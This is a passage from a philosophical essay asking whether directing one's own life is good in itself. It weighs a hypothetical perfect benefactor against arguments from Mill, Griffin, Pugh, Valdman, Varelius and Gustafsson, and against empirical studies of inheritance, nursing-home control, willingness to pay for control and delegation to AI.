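In 1891 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote that parents who leave a son enormous wealth generally deaden his talents and energies. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen tested this in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using American tax returns from before and after people inherited. The economist Donald Cox reviews their results and later ones in IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*. Among single workers who inherited $150,000 or more in 1982 dollars, 18.2% had left the labour force two to three years later, compared with 4.6% of those who inherited $25,000 or less. The difference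 was much smaller for couples in which both partners worked. One partner had stopped working in 30.9% of the couples with large inheritances and 26.2% of those with small ones.

Later studies found effects of very different sizes. In American survey data, men who inherited $125,000 (in 2013 dollars) worked only about 14 fewer hours a year. Among people in their fifties and early sixties, inheriting the same sum raised the chance of retiring earlier than planned by 4.3 percentage points if they had expected it and 10.3 points if they hadn't. *Heterogeneity of the Carnegie Effect* (Bø, Halvorsen and Thoresen, 2018) used records for the whole population of Norway and found that people who received large inheritances worked 7 to 10 percent less per year for the first six years. Contrary to Carnegie's fear, some heirs work more. In one sample, inheriting $100,000 (in 1982 dollars) made people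 3.3 percentage points more likely to become self-employed, and people who become self-employed tend to work longer hours.

These figures don't show how much of the change the money caused. IZA World of Labor points out that parents may leave more to children who earn little, and that some people cut their hours to care for a dying parent shortly before they inherit. People who later inherited more were also less likely to be working before the money arrived. They may have been relying on the inheritance, which would support Yudkowsky's worry about people who trust in help, or their parents may have left them more to make up for their low earnings.

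Even if the money caused all of the change, the finding would support Carnegie's view more than Mill's. Someone who leaves a dull job after inheriting may be directing her life more than before, and tax records don't show whether her judgement got worse. An inheritance also resembles the fixed gift in Yudkowsky's money example, not the guaranteed total. The inheritance studies therefore show that people work somewhat less when they need the money less, but not what happens when somebody else makes the decisions.

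*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, describes an experiment in a Connecticut nursing home. They picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each a different treatment. On one floor, the home's administrator gave a talk telling residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they made choices and looked after a plant. On the other, the administrator's talk stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. The first group improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average happiness rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 in the first group and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the second, between a week before the talks and three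 weeks after.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The happiness figures come from 45 people, with 51% not responding. Because the researchers assigned whole floors, one to each treatment, a kinder nurse or sunnier rooms on one floor could have produced the same result. A follow-up after eighteen months reported that fewer residents had died in the group given responsibility, which became the study's best-known finding. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the correction the journal printed a year later. The *z*-score, which measures how far a result is from what would be expected by chance, should have been 1.73, not 3.14. The correction called the result "only marginally significant", since the usual threshold is about 1.96. A result that misses the threshold in a small study neither establishes nor rules out an effect, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no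 true effect on mortality.

Later work also suggests that having more control improves people's health, but doesn't prove it. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* cites a study in which nursing homes became more homelike and more responsive to residents, who then had fewer adverse health events. The homes changed their layout as well as their routines, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from giving residents more say. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for twelve years and found, after adjusting for age and other factors, that people who felt more in control were less likely to die. But failing health can make people feel less in control, which would produce the same pattern. The study also measured how much control people felt they had, not how much they actually had. A benefactor could make people feel in control while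 deciding everything for them, as with the student whose father has secretly bribed the examiner.

The clearest evidence about ability and persistence comes from an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). One group had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems of a series, while a control group worked without one. The assisted group solved more of these problems and gave up less often. After the researchers removed the AI, the same group solved an average of 57% of the problems that followed and skipped 20%, which was worse than the control group on both measures.

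Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but someone in the assisted group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. The assisted group may therefore have kept weak participants like those excluded from the control group. The experiment also measured what happened soon after the help stopped, and people might recover with practice. Still, the rise in skipping fits Mill's prediction better than anything in the inheritance data, because it suggests that assisted people became less willing to try, even though they could no longer get answers any other way.

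Together, these studies make it likely that help which replaces people's own effort can reduce how hard they try, at least for a while. None shows that whole populations become passive, and none involved a helper who aimed to make people more capable, as a perfect benefactor might well do.

### Could a benefactor train us?

A perfect benefactor that cared about the nurse's abilities would not do everything for her. It could set her problems that are slightly too hard, let her fail at some and withhold the answers. Good teachers already do this, and they decide what their pupils will study without stunting their abilities. So the development argument shows at most that people need to make some real decisions, not that every kind of outside control stunts them.

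It is harder to say how real the decisions have to be. *On Liberty* states that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in making a choice. But a trainee pilot in a simulator makes hundreds of choices without anyone's life depending on them. The benefactor could give the nurse simulated careers, or let her decide everything about her cello playing and nothing about her job. Mill would predict that she'd lose interest, because he thinks few people exert their minds unless they expect some practical result. The effort people put into chess suggests that he underestimated how hard they will work at something that has little effect outside the game.

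Some abilities may nevertheless need real stakes. *On Liberty* lists what a person uses when she chooses her own plan of life, ending with the firmness and self-control to hold to her decision. She would find it difficult to practise keeping to a hard decision about a marriage or a career in a simulation she knows will soon end. The benefactor could hide from her that it was a simulation, but then she would lose much of her understanding of her own situation, which is part of self-direction. Or it could let her make some of the decisions for real, and to that extent it would give her back control of her future.

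Mill's point about education adds a further difficulty. If the training works, the nurse will probably want to use her judgement on her own life. If the benefactor refuses, she will be frustrated, and if it removes the wish, it will undo part of what it taught her. This is a prediction about human beings as they are, and some might be content to be highly capable and never in charge. Still, the difficulty suggests that the development argument holds up better than the other two, because a benefactor can know what is good for her and avoid mistakes, but it can't make her good at running her life by running it for her.

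### Is developed ability a result or a part?

Mill doesn't make clear whether self-direction produces developed abilities or partly consists in them. In one place he compares mental powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Muscle is a result of exercise, and a drug might in principle build the same muscle. Elsewhere he compares human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces, and here growth is what the tree's life consists of. In a single sentence, *On Liberty* says both that "Individuality is the same thing with development" and that cultivating individuality *produces* well-developed human beings.

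Having an ability is different from using it. The nurse can weigh up a job offer because she has weighed up earlier ones, but she might have acquired that ability through training instead, and she would keep it for some time after a benefactor took over. Using it on an offer that is really hers to accept or refuse is part of directing her own life. Nobody else can do this for her, because then she wouldn't be the one deciding.

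In some of his most forceful passages, Mill defends self-direction on grounds other than its practical benefits. He accepts that a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgement, but asks what his comparative worth as a human being would be. He also says it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the poorly developed people of his day for automatons that built the same houses and fought the same battles. The practical results are the same in both comparisons, so he must be appealing to a value in people living by their own judgement. Anyone who accepts that appeal is treating the exercise of judgement as good for its own sake, and would be counting it twice if they also listed it among the useful effects of self-direction.

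## What would be missing under a perfect benefactor

Later philosophers turned Mill's judgement about the automatons into an argument about benevolent rulers. Pugh (2020) calls it the Personal Despot Argument in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. This argument is the main reason to think that a perfect benefactor would take something from the nurse that it could not make up for.

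### The personal despot

James Griffin gives a short version of the argument in *Well-Being* (1986). He imagines being convinced that a personal despot would give him more desirable experiences than he gets for himself. He answers that he would still "want to go on being my own master". Pugh finds the same thought in Mill, who held that a sensible person's own way of laying out his life is the best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in other respects. Pugh concludes that governing one's own life is valuable for its own sake, and is part of a person's well-being as well as a means to it.

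The argument can be set out in steps:

1. We would refuse to let a personal despot run our lives, even if we believed that the despot would run them better.
2. Neither fear of the despot's errors nor the loss of some other good explains our refusal.
3. Our refusal is not a mistake.
4. So self-direction has final value.

The conclusion is offered as the best explanation of a refusal that seems reasonable and that nothing else accounts for. It therefore does not follow with certainty, and a critic can attack any of the three premises or suggest a better explanation.

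Griffin's example doesn't fully support the argument. His despot offers only better experiences, and someone might refuse because she also wants true beliefs and real friends. Her refusal would show at most that we care about more than experience. The nurse's benefactor also provides friends and knowledge, so refusing that offer would be much stronger evidence, but it is harder to be sure that people would refuse it.

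Pugh aims the argument mainly at hedonism. If only pleasant experience is good for a person, someone who refuses a despot who would provide more of it is choosing a worse life. Two other theories of well-being can make sense of the refusal. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and many people want to make their own decisions. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and self-direction could be on the list. The two theories differ when someone doesn't care who runs her life. On a desire theory, a benefactor's takeover deprives her of nothing, but on a list that includes self-direction, it makes her life worse in one respect.

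Pugh thinks life under the despot would be "severely impoverished" but not worthless, because its pleasures would still count for something. He also argues that the value lies in both making a decision and acting on it. A person who pursues an aim she never autonomously adopted lacks this good, and so does a person who deliberates well but can't act on any of her conclusions. Epictetus, the philosopher who was a slave, is not an exception, because he could still act on his decision to do philosophy. On this view, a benefactor who let the nurse form opinions about her career but chose the career for her would not have left her with even part of this good.

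### Steering and the feeling of steering

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), helps to separate directing one's life from believing that one directs it. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. It could also give her the experience of weighing a job offer and turning it down, so she would feel sure that she was directing her life when she wasn't. By contrast, the nurse under an open benefactor has real patients and friends but knows that she isn't directing her life.

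If only the feeling of control mattered, a benefactor could remove the objection to its control by keeping its work secret. Many people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine, which suggests that they want more than the feeling. But their refusal doesn't show how much they care about shaping their own future in particular, because anyone in the machine also loses her friends and her knowledge of the world.

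These refusals may also not reflect a settled view about value. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, because of a mistake, and could now leave. Roughly half chose to stay when told only that their real lives were quite different. A large majority chose to stay when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and about half did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that most people he asked refused Nozick's original machine, but that a narrow majority favoured the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one. People who refuse the machine are therefore partly expressing a preference for the life they already have.

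The same preference could explain why we refuse the despot. We imagine giving up a familiar life that we run ourselves for an unfamiliar one that someone else arranges. Suppose the nurse learns at forty that a benefactor has arranged everything for her since she left school, and it offers to stop. She might well ask it to continue. If most people would, familiarity explains much of the original refusal.

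But reversing the question works less well for control than for the machine. By offering to stop, the benefactor gives the nurse the final say, and if it would leave whenever she asked, she would be its employer from then on. Her answer would show whom she wants to employ. It is fairer to go back to the matched pair of lives from the adapted version of Moore's test and ask which is better for the person living it when nobody ever makes such an offer. The judge then has no familiar life to protect and no power to hand over. This question is harder than Griffin's, and people will probably answer it less confidently than he answered his.

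### Leaving decisions to better deciders

Mikhail Valdman accepts that we might turn the despot down, but thinks we misunderstand why. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), he argues that we confuse the value of making our own decisions with the value of having those decisions reflect our deepest goals. A despot might change what we care about to make us happier. To remove this threat, Valdman replaces the despot with a committee of personal experts that takes our values as they are and is better than we are at working out how to live by them. As Pugh describes it, the committee would step in only when our reasoning about how to reach our own goals went wrong. Valdman thinks we should prefer this committee to governing ourselves, and points out that we already hand over many decisions, such as how to manage our money.

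In Enoch's terms, Valdman holds that non-alienation is valuable and sovereignty is not. The benefactor who keeps the nurse on the ward, correctly judging that she would regret leaving, is an infallible version of Valdman's committee. If Valdman is right, the nurse should be glad to have such a benefactor.

The comparison with money managers is weaker than it looks, because people who hire a financial adviser choose her, tell her what they want and can dismiss her. They also hand over only one part of their lives. Their calm about this shows that they don't insist on making every decision themselves, but not that they would be content to permanently have no final say about anything, as the committee's clients would have to accept if they could never overrule it.

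Pugh replies to Valdman with an example about the piano. Someone who wants only to hit the right notes of Rachmaninov's second concerto would lose nothing by downloading the skill. But someone who wants to play the concerto according to her own interpretation has to decide for herself which phrases to stress and how hard to press the keys. If a committee made those decisions, she would not achieve her goal at all. Pugh borrows Rob Goodman's distinction between outcome goods, the benefits an activity produces, and process goods, which lie in doing the activity well. A committee can supply outcome goods such as financial security, but it can't supply process goods on someone's behalf.

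Valdman could accept all of this. A good committee would see that the pianist wants to interpret the music herself, and would let her. It would also leave the nurse's cello playing to her, along with anything else she valued doing herself, while still choosing her job and city. So the piano example shows that some activities have to be one's own, but not that running one's life is one of them.

The nurse's values and the facts usually don't pick out one best career. She wants to be useful, to see her children and to do something difficult, and different careers would serve these aims in different proportions. If there were always one best career, choosing it would be like finding the right notes, and she could leave the task to anyone competent. But deciding how much weight to give each aim is closer to interpreting the concerto, and the committee would have to supply an interpretation of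 its own. This seems to me the best answer to Valdman, though it applies only to decisions that a person's existing values leave open. If she is about to take a job that plainly defeats everything she cares about, it gives her no reason to resent the committee for stopping her.

Pugh has another reply, which concedes more than he suggests. He distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns a particular decision, from global autonomy, which depends on how far a person lives by her long-term plans and commitments. The committee overrides some local decisions to help people live by their commitments. Pugh therefore thinks that if we prefer the committee, we are putting global autonomy ahead of local autonomy, not denying that autonomy has final value. Similarly, he says that patients who tell their doctor to do whatever she thinks best may be expressing their autonomy, because they trust her to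 serve their aims better than they could themselves.

Global autonomy, on this definition, is very close to what Valdman says we really care about. A perfect benefactor could give the nurse a great deal of it while refusing all her requests. If this is the kind of autonomy that has final value, the benefactor takes little from her, and the Personal Despot Argument works only against despots who tamper with people's values. Pugh could avoid this result by saying that a person must do the shaping herself, and he quotes Ronald Dworkin's view that autonomy makes each of us "responsible for shaping his own life". But then global autonomy includes having a say in how one's life goes, and the committee reduces it after all. A defender of self-direction needs this stronger reading.

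### Would a reasonable person refuse?

Jukka Varelius attacks the argument's first premise in *The Value of Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (2006). He begins with a patient who knows that his physician is better at judging which treatment would be good for him but still wants to decide for himself. Since illness might have affected the patient's judgement, Varelius then imagines a healthy woman who has failed for years to find a suitable husband or a job she likes. She knows that studies show people are considerably more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts choose for them. Varelius thinks that she would welcome the experts' help, and that she could hesitate only if she didn't much want a good marriage and career.

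Suppose she insists on choosing for herself anyway. She marries twice and divorces twice, comes to hate her work and starts to drink. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she says she is proud of one thing, that she brought about the disaster herself. Varelius says we can hear this only as a bitter joke. He argues that if self-direction had value apart from what it leads to, she could have meant it seriously.

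A defender can reply that her self-direction had some value but far too little to console her. This is fair, since a good can be real and still be outweighed. Jonathan Glover, who believes that we value running our own lives, accepts that we might give this up to escape hideous torture. But the reply doesn't address Varelius's further claim that bad choices are *worse* for us the more they are our own. Someone who has committed what she considers a terrible crime takes no comfort in having freely decided to do it.

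If Varelius is right about this, self-direction does not simply add a fixed amount of value to a life. Suppose the good things in one life are worth 100 and the bad things in another are worth −100. If self-direction always adds 10, the lives are worth 110 and −90 when self-directed, so it is better to ruin your own life than to have somebody else ruin it. If self-direction instead makes whatever happens count for a tenth more, they are worth 110 and −110, so it is worse to ruin your own life. The second pattern fits both the unhappy woman's joke and the ordinary pride people take in their own successes.

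Pugh comes close to this view when he says that autonomy makes other goods contribute more to a life, because through it the person herself can be said to achieve them. He doesn't extend the idea to bad things. He imagines a man who enjoys hurting people and builds his life around it, and sees no good reason to think that the man is worse off for doing this autonomously. Unlike the unhappy woman, however, this man is content with how he lives. If self-direction does amplify both good and bad, a benefactor takes more from someone whose self-run life would have been good than from someone whose life would have been a failure. Self-direction would also not be a basic good in the strict sense, because its value would depend on the other goods around it.

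Varelius also considers a woman who is happy with her fiancé and career, and to whom the experts can offer only a small improvement. She may well refuse, but he thinks this would probably be because she is attached to this man and this job and doubts that strangers could do better for her. When he examines his own reluctance to let others choose for him, he says he finds only a belief that nobody else knows enough about him, and no thoughts about agency or self-creation.

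We can remove the attachment by changing the example so that the nurse receives the same offer at eighteen, with no partner and no profession. Distrust is harder to remove, because telling people to assume that the experts are reliable doesn't make them believe it. This is a weakness in the second premise of the Personal Despot Argument that thought experiments alone can't repair. It is one reason experiments that measure what people believe about their own and other people's abilities are relevant here.

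Another explanation for the refusal is that people dislike having a master. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) distinguishes several ideas that philosophers call autonomy, including governing oneself and being independent of other people's wills. A despot takes away both. To separate them, suppose that luck alone gives the nurse the life that the benefactor would have arranged. Every post she wants happens to be the only one available, and she keeps running into the people she will love. Nobody rules her, but she does no more to shape her life than she would have under the benefactor. Most of us would find this life less objectionable than the arranged one, so some of our resistance to the despot is probably resistance to being ruled. Still, she might wish that she'd had more to do with how her life turned out, and that wish can't be about a master because she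 never had one.

Varelius also objects that handing over one's choices is compatible with being autonomous. If the nurse freely asks experts to choose her job, and can withdraw her request, she arguably remains in control of what they do, like a patient who consents to an operation without approving every cut. If they choose well, her life may even go more as she wants than before. So, he argues, our refusal to hand over choices can't show that we value autonomy. This is a good objection to the view that all delegation destroys autonomy. But it doesn't apply to a benefactor who never asked her, and it is weaker if she can't change her mind, because she would then have made one large decision about her future and lost control over the rest.

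### Goods that nobody can supply ready-made

Some philosophers think a perfect benefactor is impossible in principle, because a person's own choices partly determine what is good for her. If so, the benefactor could not give the nurse a better life, since nothing would count as better for her until she had chosen. This argument contains at least three claims, which support self-direction to very different degrees.

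One view is that a person's own desires and goals determine what is good for her. If an autonomous woman with diabetes decides not to take insulin, then on this view insulin is not in her interest, however sick she becomes. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, rejects this view and argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. Even if the view were true, it would not explain what is missing under a perfect benefactor, because a benefactor who could read her aims accurately would know what was good for her and could provide it.

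Another is the claim, about the nurse's choice between teaching and research, that choosing can settle a question that had no answer before. Pugh's view of value allows for this. He holds that truths about how different goods compare are often imprecise, so reasonable people can weigh the same goods differently without anyone being wrong.

If the nurse makes a career right for her by committing herself to it, she does something that the benefactor can't do for her. Yet people often commit themselves to things they never chose. They love their brothers and sisters, and some people in arranged marriages become as devoted as couples who found each other. The benefactor could therefore assign the nurse to teaching and wait for her to embrace it. She would have to commit herself, but she could do that after the decision as well as before. The claim that commitment makes a career right shows that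 a good life needs the person's own participation, but it doesn't show that she has to choose the direction of her life.

The remaining claim is about goods that contain a choice. A promise someone makes in your name without your agreement isn't yours. A friend's loyalty would be worth much less to you if you learned that somebody had compelled it. Pugh's concerto is another example. A benefactor who wanted the nurse to have these goods would have to leave her and her friends some real decisions.

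This complicates the comparison between the nurse's two lives. We wanted an arranged life that was better in every respect except self-direction, but taking away all of her choices would also take away her promises, some of her achievements and perhaps part of her friendships. These losses create a difficulty for defenders of self-direction, who sometimes treat them as support for their view. Each of these goods could already be on the list in its own right, and if the nurse loses nothing else under the benefactor, adding self-direction to the list would count the same losses twice.

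To show that something would still be missing, a defender has to give the nurse all of these goods back. She would then make and keep promises, choose her friends and interpret the concerto, while the benefactor would decide only the large-scale course of her life, including where she lives, what she works at and when she changes direction. Judgements about this life will differ, but it does seem to lack something that the self-run life has, because she could not truthfully explain its main turning points by her own reasons. That impression is weaker than the immediate reaction to a despot, but the claim that self-direction is a *basic* good depends on it.

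### What people will pay to stay in control

Economists have tried to test whether people want control for its own sake by asking them to pay for it. If someone gives up money to make a decision herself, and we know she doesn't expect a better result from doing so, then fear of error can't fully explain her choice.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game in which a principal and an agent preferred different projects. Each principal stated the least effort she would require from the agent before letting the agent decide. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her. Later the principals put prices on lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities as those two options, but with no decision attached. On average they valued the lottery that matched handing over the decision about 17% more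 highly than the one that matched keeping it. So in the game they had accepted worse prospects to keep the decision. Unlike a perfect benefactor, however, the agents wanted a different outcome from the principals.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes an experiment in which nobody's interests conflicted. Participants chose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. The researchers had separately asked participants how likely they thought each of these correct answers was. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to rely on herself.

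In the experiment described in Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper, participants looked at each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chances before they knew about the bets. When choosing, they saw only their two estimates, not the questions, so they could not reconsider their chances. Each bet paid $20, and the average premium for control was between $0.62 and $1.19, equivalent to accepting a chance of winning three to six percentage points lower. The most common individual premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants paid something for control, and a few paid to avoid it.

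Overconfidence is the obvious rival explanation, so the researchers measured beliefs directly. They also considered ambiguity, since people know less about a partner's ability than about their own and may dislike the uncertainty. In some sessions they told participants how confident the partner was, how well he had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly, but the premium hardly fell. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, likewise measured how good people thought they were at a simple choice task, and found that they still paid to control their own payoff, whether they stood to win money or to lose it. The participants seemed to know that they were giving up money. That counts against the idea that their preference is just a miscalculation, although people can knowingly do things they have no good reason to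 do.

None of these experiments offered people a benefactor. In the quiz experiment, the partner was not trying to help or rule anybody, and participants themselves decided whether to bet on the partner. People paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance. This is close to one ingredient of self-direction, that outcomes depend on what a person does, but it is not the same as having the final say.

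Estache (2025) reports a later experiment in which people who solved tasks preferred payment for their own answer to payment for a partner's, as in earlier work. The preference disappeared when the alternative was a lottery that picked one of the two answers with equal probability. One explanation is that people object to giving a particular person control over their payment, which would support the idea that resistance to a despot is largely resistance to having a master. Another is that a 50% chance of having their own answer count was enough to satisfy them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the lottery removed the partner's sole control but also left participants with some of their own. Testing a lottery between two strangers' answers would help to separate the two explanations.

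Research on delegating to AI has produced similar results. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, on hiring and forecasting, in which people could leave decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told that these agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. So people who refuse an algorithm's help may be reluctant to give up decisions in general, rather than especially suspicious of machines.

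In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that made suggestions, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with an AI delegate that could act without the player's approval. Players could ignore the AI in every game. Afterwards, 44% said they would want the adviser in future, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But only the games with a delegate showed signs of a better result. Groups in those games captured about 8 percentage points more of the largest possible gain than groups without AI had in an earlier experiment.

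Players who preferred the adviser probably weren't choosing to give up a better result in exchange for control. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players that the AI bargained better than people do, so they may not have thought they were giving anything up. The delegate's advantage was also uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The players gave mixed reasons for their choices. One liked the adviser because "I still have full control", while another, who chose the delegate, wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

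People's willingness to delegate also depends heavily on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey of 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. Many were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight or the final decision, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, TWI, a Swiss economics institute, reports that most people readily let an algorithm choose between gambles for them if it maximised the average payoff. Clearly fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to choose as they would have. People may be more willing to delegate a calculation than to let something else exercise their own taste. This is awkward for Valdman, whose committee is attractive because it works from each client's own values.

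The experiments support the second premise of the Personal Despot Argument better than its third. They make it likely that some people want control for more than its expected results, at least when the stakes are small, but they don't show that those people are right to want it. If someone paid extra for a lottery ticket with her birthday on it, we wouldn't conclude that the ticket had final value. A hedonist can add that participants were buying a pleasant feeling of being in charge, which would make control a means. To answer the hedonist, an experimenter would have to offer people a choice between real control and an imitation that they could never tell from the real thing, and see whether they would pay more for the real one.

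The prices also don't measure how much self-direction matters over a whole life. A student who gives up a dollar to rely on her own quiz answer might give up far more to choose her own husband, or she might welcome expert help with a decision that could make her miserable for years.

People also differ in whether they want control. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp measured how much people valued making a choice when it brought them no practical benefit. A majority valued it, but a substantial minority preferred not to choose. If self-direction is good only for those who want it, a perfect benefactor could take over that minority's lives without depriving them of anything good. If it is good for everyone, they would lose something they are glad to be rid of, and a defender of this view would have to explain to them why it was good for them.

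## Whether having a choice is good in itself

Someone who thinks control is good even for people who don't want it could argue that having options has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake. What a benefactor takes from the nurse would then be found in her option sets. An option set is the list of alternatives open to a person, exactly one of which will come about. Someone who can buy insurance or go without has a set of two, and someone whom the law forces to buy it has a set of one. If having options has final value, the set of two should be better even for a person who would buy the insurance either way.

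### Fasting, refusing and choosing between good things

The economist Amartya Sen compares two starving people. One has no choice, while the other could eat but refuses for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person's situation is better overall. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, notes that Sen also considers another description, in which the two outcomes differ because only the second person is fasting. But fasting means going without food one could have eaten, so this description still depends on what the person could have chosen.

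Sen's example is persuasive partly because the second person has more than an extra option. Her hunger expresses her faith, and she can stop if it becomes dangerous. For a cleaner test, suppose a hospital either assigns the nurse to a ward or offers her a choice between the ward and a clinic, knowing that she will pick the ward. The offer still seems slightly better, but the difference is much less striking than in his example.

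Many people seem to value options for their own sake. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers, and an overwhelming majority attached final value to freedom. Most also judged how much freedom a set offered by the number of options in it. These answers show that the view is popular, but it could still be inconsistent.

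In "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), the philosopher Thomas Hurka offers a reason to think that having a choice is good in itself. He treats agency as an ideal of making an impact on the world and determining facts about it. Someone who chooses the best of ten options also determines that the other nine don't happen. Hurka writes that she is able "to say no nine times", and she is responsible for those refusals. If she had been given the same thing without alternatives, she would not have rejected anything.

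Gerald Dworkin pointed out an uncomfortable consequence of valuing options in this way: it would sometimes be better to choose between two things than to receive a third that you prefer to both. According to *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021), Hurka accepts this because a person who chooses is responsible for what she brings about and shapes her life more actively. Dworkin's case is a small version of the choice between the nurse's two lives, so anyone who finds the consequence absurd is already close to siding with the benefactor.

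The legal philosopher Joseph Raz puts more weight on what the options are. He thinks choice matters when different kinds of value favour different options, so that a person could reasonably choose either. He also requires the options to be good enough. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial things to decide. *Autonomy and Options* uses the example to show that a person can lose control of his life through bad luck, without coercion or manipulation.

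Raz's requirement doesn't imply that more options are always better. *Autonomy and Options* points out that people also direct their lives by closing off options, for instance when they marry. Some new options lead people away from plans they care about, as the Sirens' song lured sailors off course. Contrary to Raz, however, the paper argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range.

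### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson argues that having a choice has no final value at all. He states five conditions that he thinks must hold if it does:

1. **Rational diversity.** If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
2. **Dominated options.** Adding options that every rational person must rank below one already available doesn't improve freedom of choice.
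3. **Expansions.** Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse, as long as the old ones remain.
4. **No-choice situations.** If two sets contain one option each, neither offers better freedom of choice than the other.
5. **Transitivity.** If one set is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

"Better" here refers only to the final value of the freedom of choice a set offers. A set can be better in other ways, such as by leading to a nicer outcome.

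Suppose a person could buy insurance, go without it, or get it free. She could rationally prefer buying it because she dislikes risk, or going without because that saves money. But every rational person must prefer free insurance to both.

Suppose someone can only get free insurance, and is then also given the options of buying insurance and going without it. The third condition implies that her freedom of choice gets no worse, and the second that it gets no better, so having all three options is exactly as good as having only the free one. The third condition also implies that having all three is at least as good as having only the options of buying and going without. By the first condition, having those two options is better than being forced to buy. By transitivity, being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. The fourth condition rules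 this out, because neither situation offers any choice.

Suppose being forced to buy is worth 0 and a choice between buying and skipping is worth 10. Having the free option as well must then be worth at least 10, and having only the free option must be worth the same as having all three. But a person with only the free option has no choice, so her freedom of choice should be worth no more than 0, which contradicts the value of at least 10.

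The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts that cases like this exist has to reject at least one condition. Robert Sugden describes a case similar to the insurance one, in which a dental operation comes in three versions, one painful, one with side effects and one with neither. Gustafsson rejects the first condition, because it is the only one of the five that requires any set to offer better freedom of choice than another. He concludes that freedom of choice has only instrumental value.

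### A gift that leaves nothing to decide

Suppose the nurse is torn between ward work, where she would be most useful, and teaching, which would give her more time with her children. A benefactor adds a third post, where she would be more useful than on the ward and have more time with her children than if she taught. The other two posts stay open. She now has three options instead of two, but if she is rational, she has nothing left to decide, because the third is better in both respects.

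On Gustafsson's conditions, the benefactor's offer gives the nurse no more freedom of choice than an order to take the third post would. Yudkowsky worried that with strong help, good outcomes might stop depending on a person's choices. Here the outcome still depends on the nurse's choice, since she could turn the post down, but she has no reason to. The offer has this effect only if the third post beats the alternatives on every reasonable ranking. If it paid more but was an hour further from home, she would still have to weigh the pay against the distance.

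An example from Sen seems to contradict the fourth condition. Someone orders you to read *Cymbeline* on a Sunday when you would have chosen to read it anyway. Sen thinks it would be absurd to call you just as unfree as if they had ordered you to read a film star's memoirs. Gustafsson replies, convincingly, that Sen is talking about the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is different from the freedom to choose. A perfect benefactor who gave the nurse exactly what she would have picked would leave her entirely free to lead the life she would choose, but with no freedom to choose it. *Autonomy and Options* describes someone in this position, who gets whatever she would choose because she would choose it, and concludes that she still lacks control over her life.

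### Can bad options add anything?

Hurka would reject the second condition, since even a clearly worse option gives a person something to turn down. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose boss lets her keep her salary or lower it to any amount, without pressuring her to lower it. She has more options than before, but it is hard to believe she has gained anything of final value.

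He also argues for the second condition in two steps, which Cote retells with oranges. You have one orange, and someone offers you a choice between it and two more just like it. You have gained nothing a rational person could care about. Then one of the extra oranges rots and the other dries out. You still have three options, but two are now worse, so this can't have improved your freedom of choice either. One good orange and two bad ones are therefore no better, in this respect, than one good orange.

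Cote rejects both steps. When the oranges are alike, your choice makes a tiny difference to your life, and you are responsible for that difference. After two of them have spoiled, it makes a larger difference, so you are responsible for more. Cote adds that people often choose irrationally, and that someone might be proud of avoiding such mistakes.

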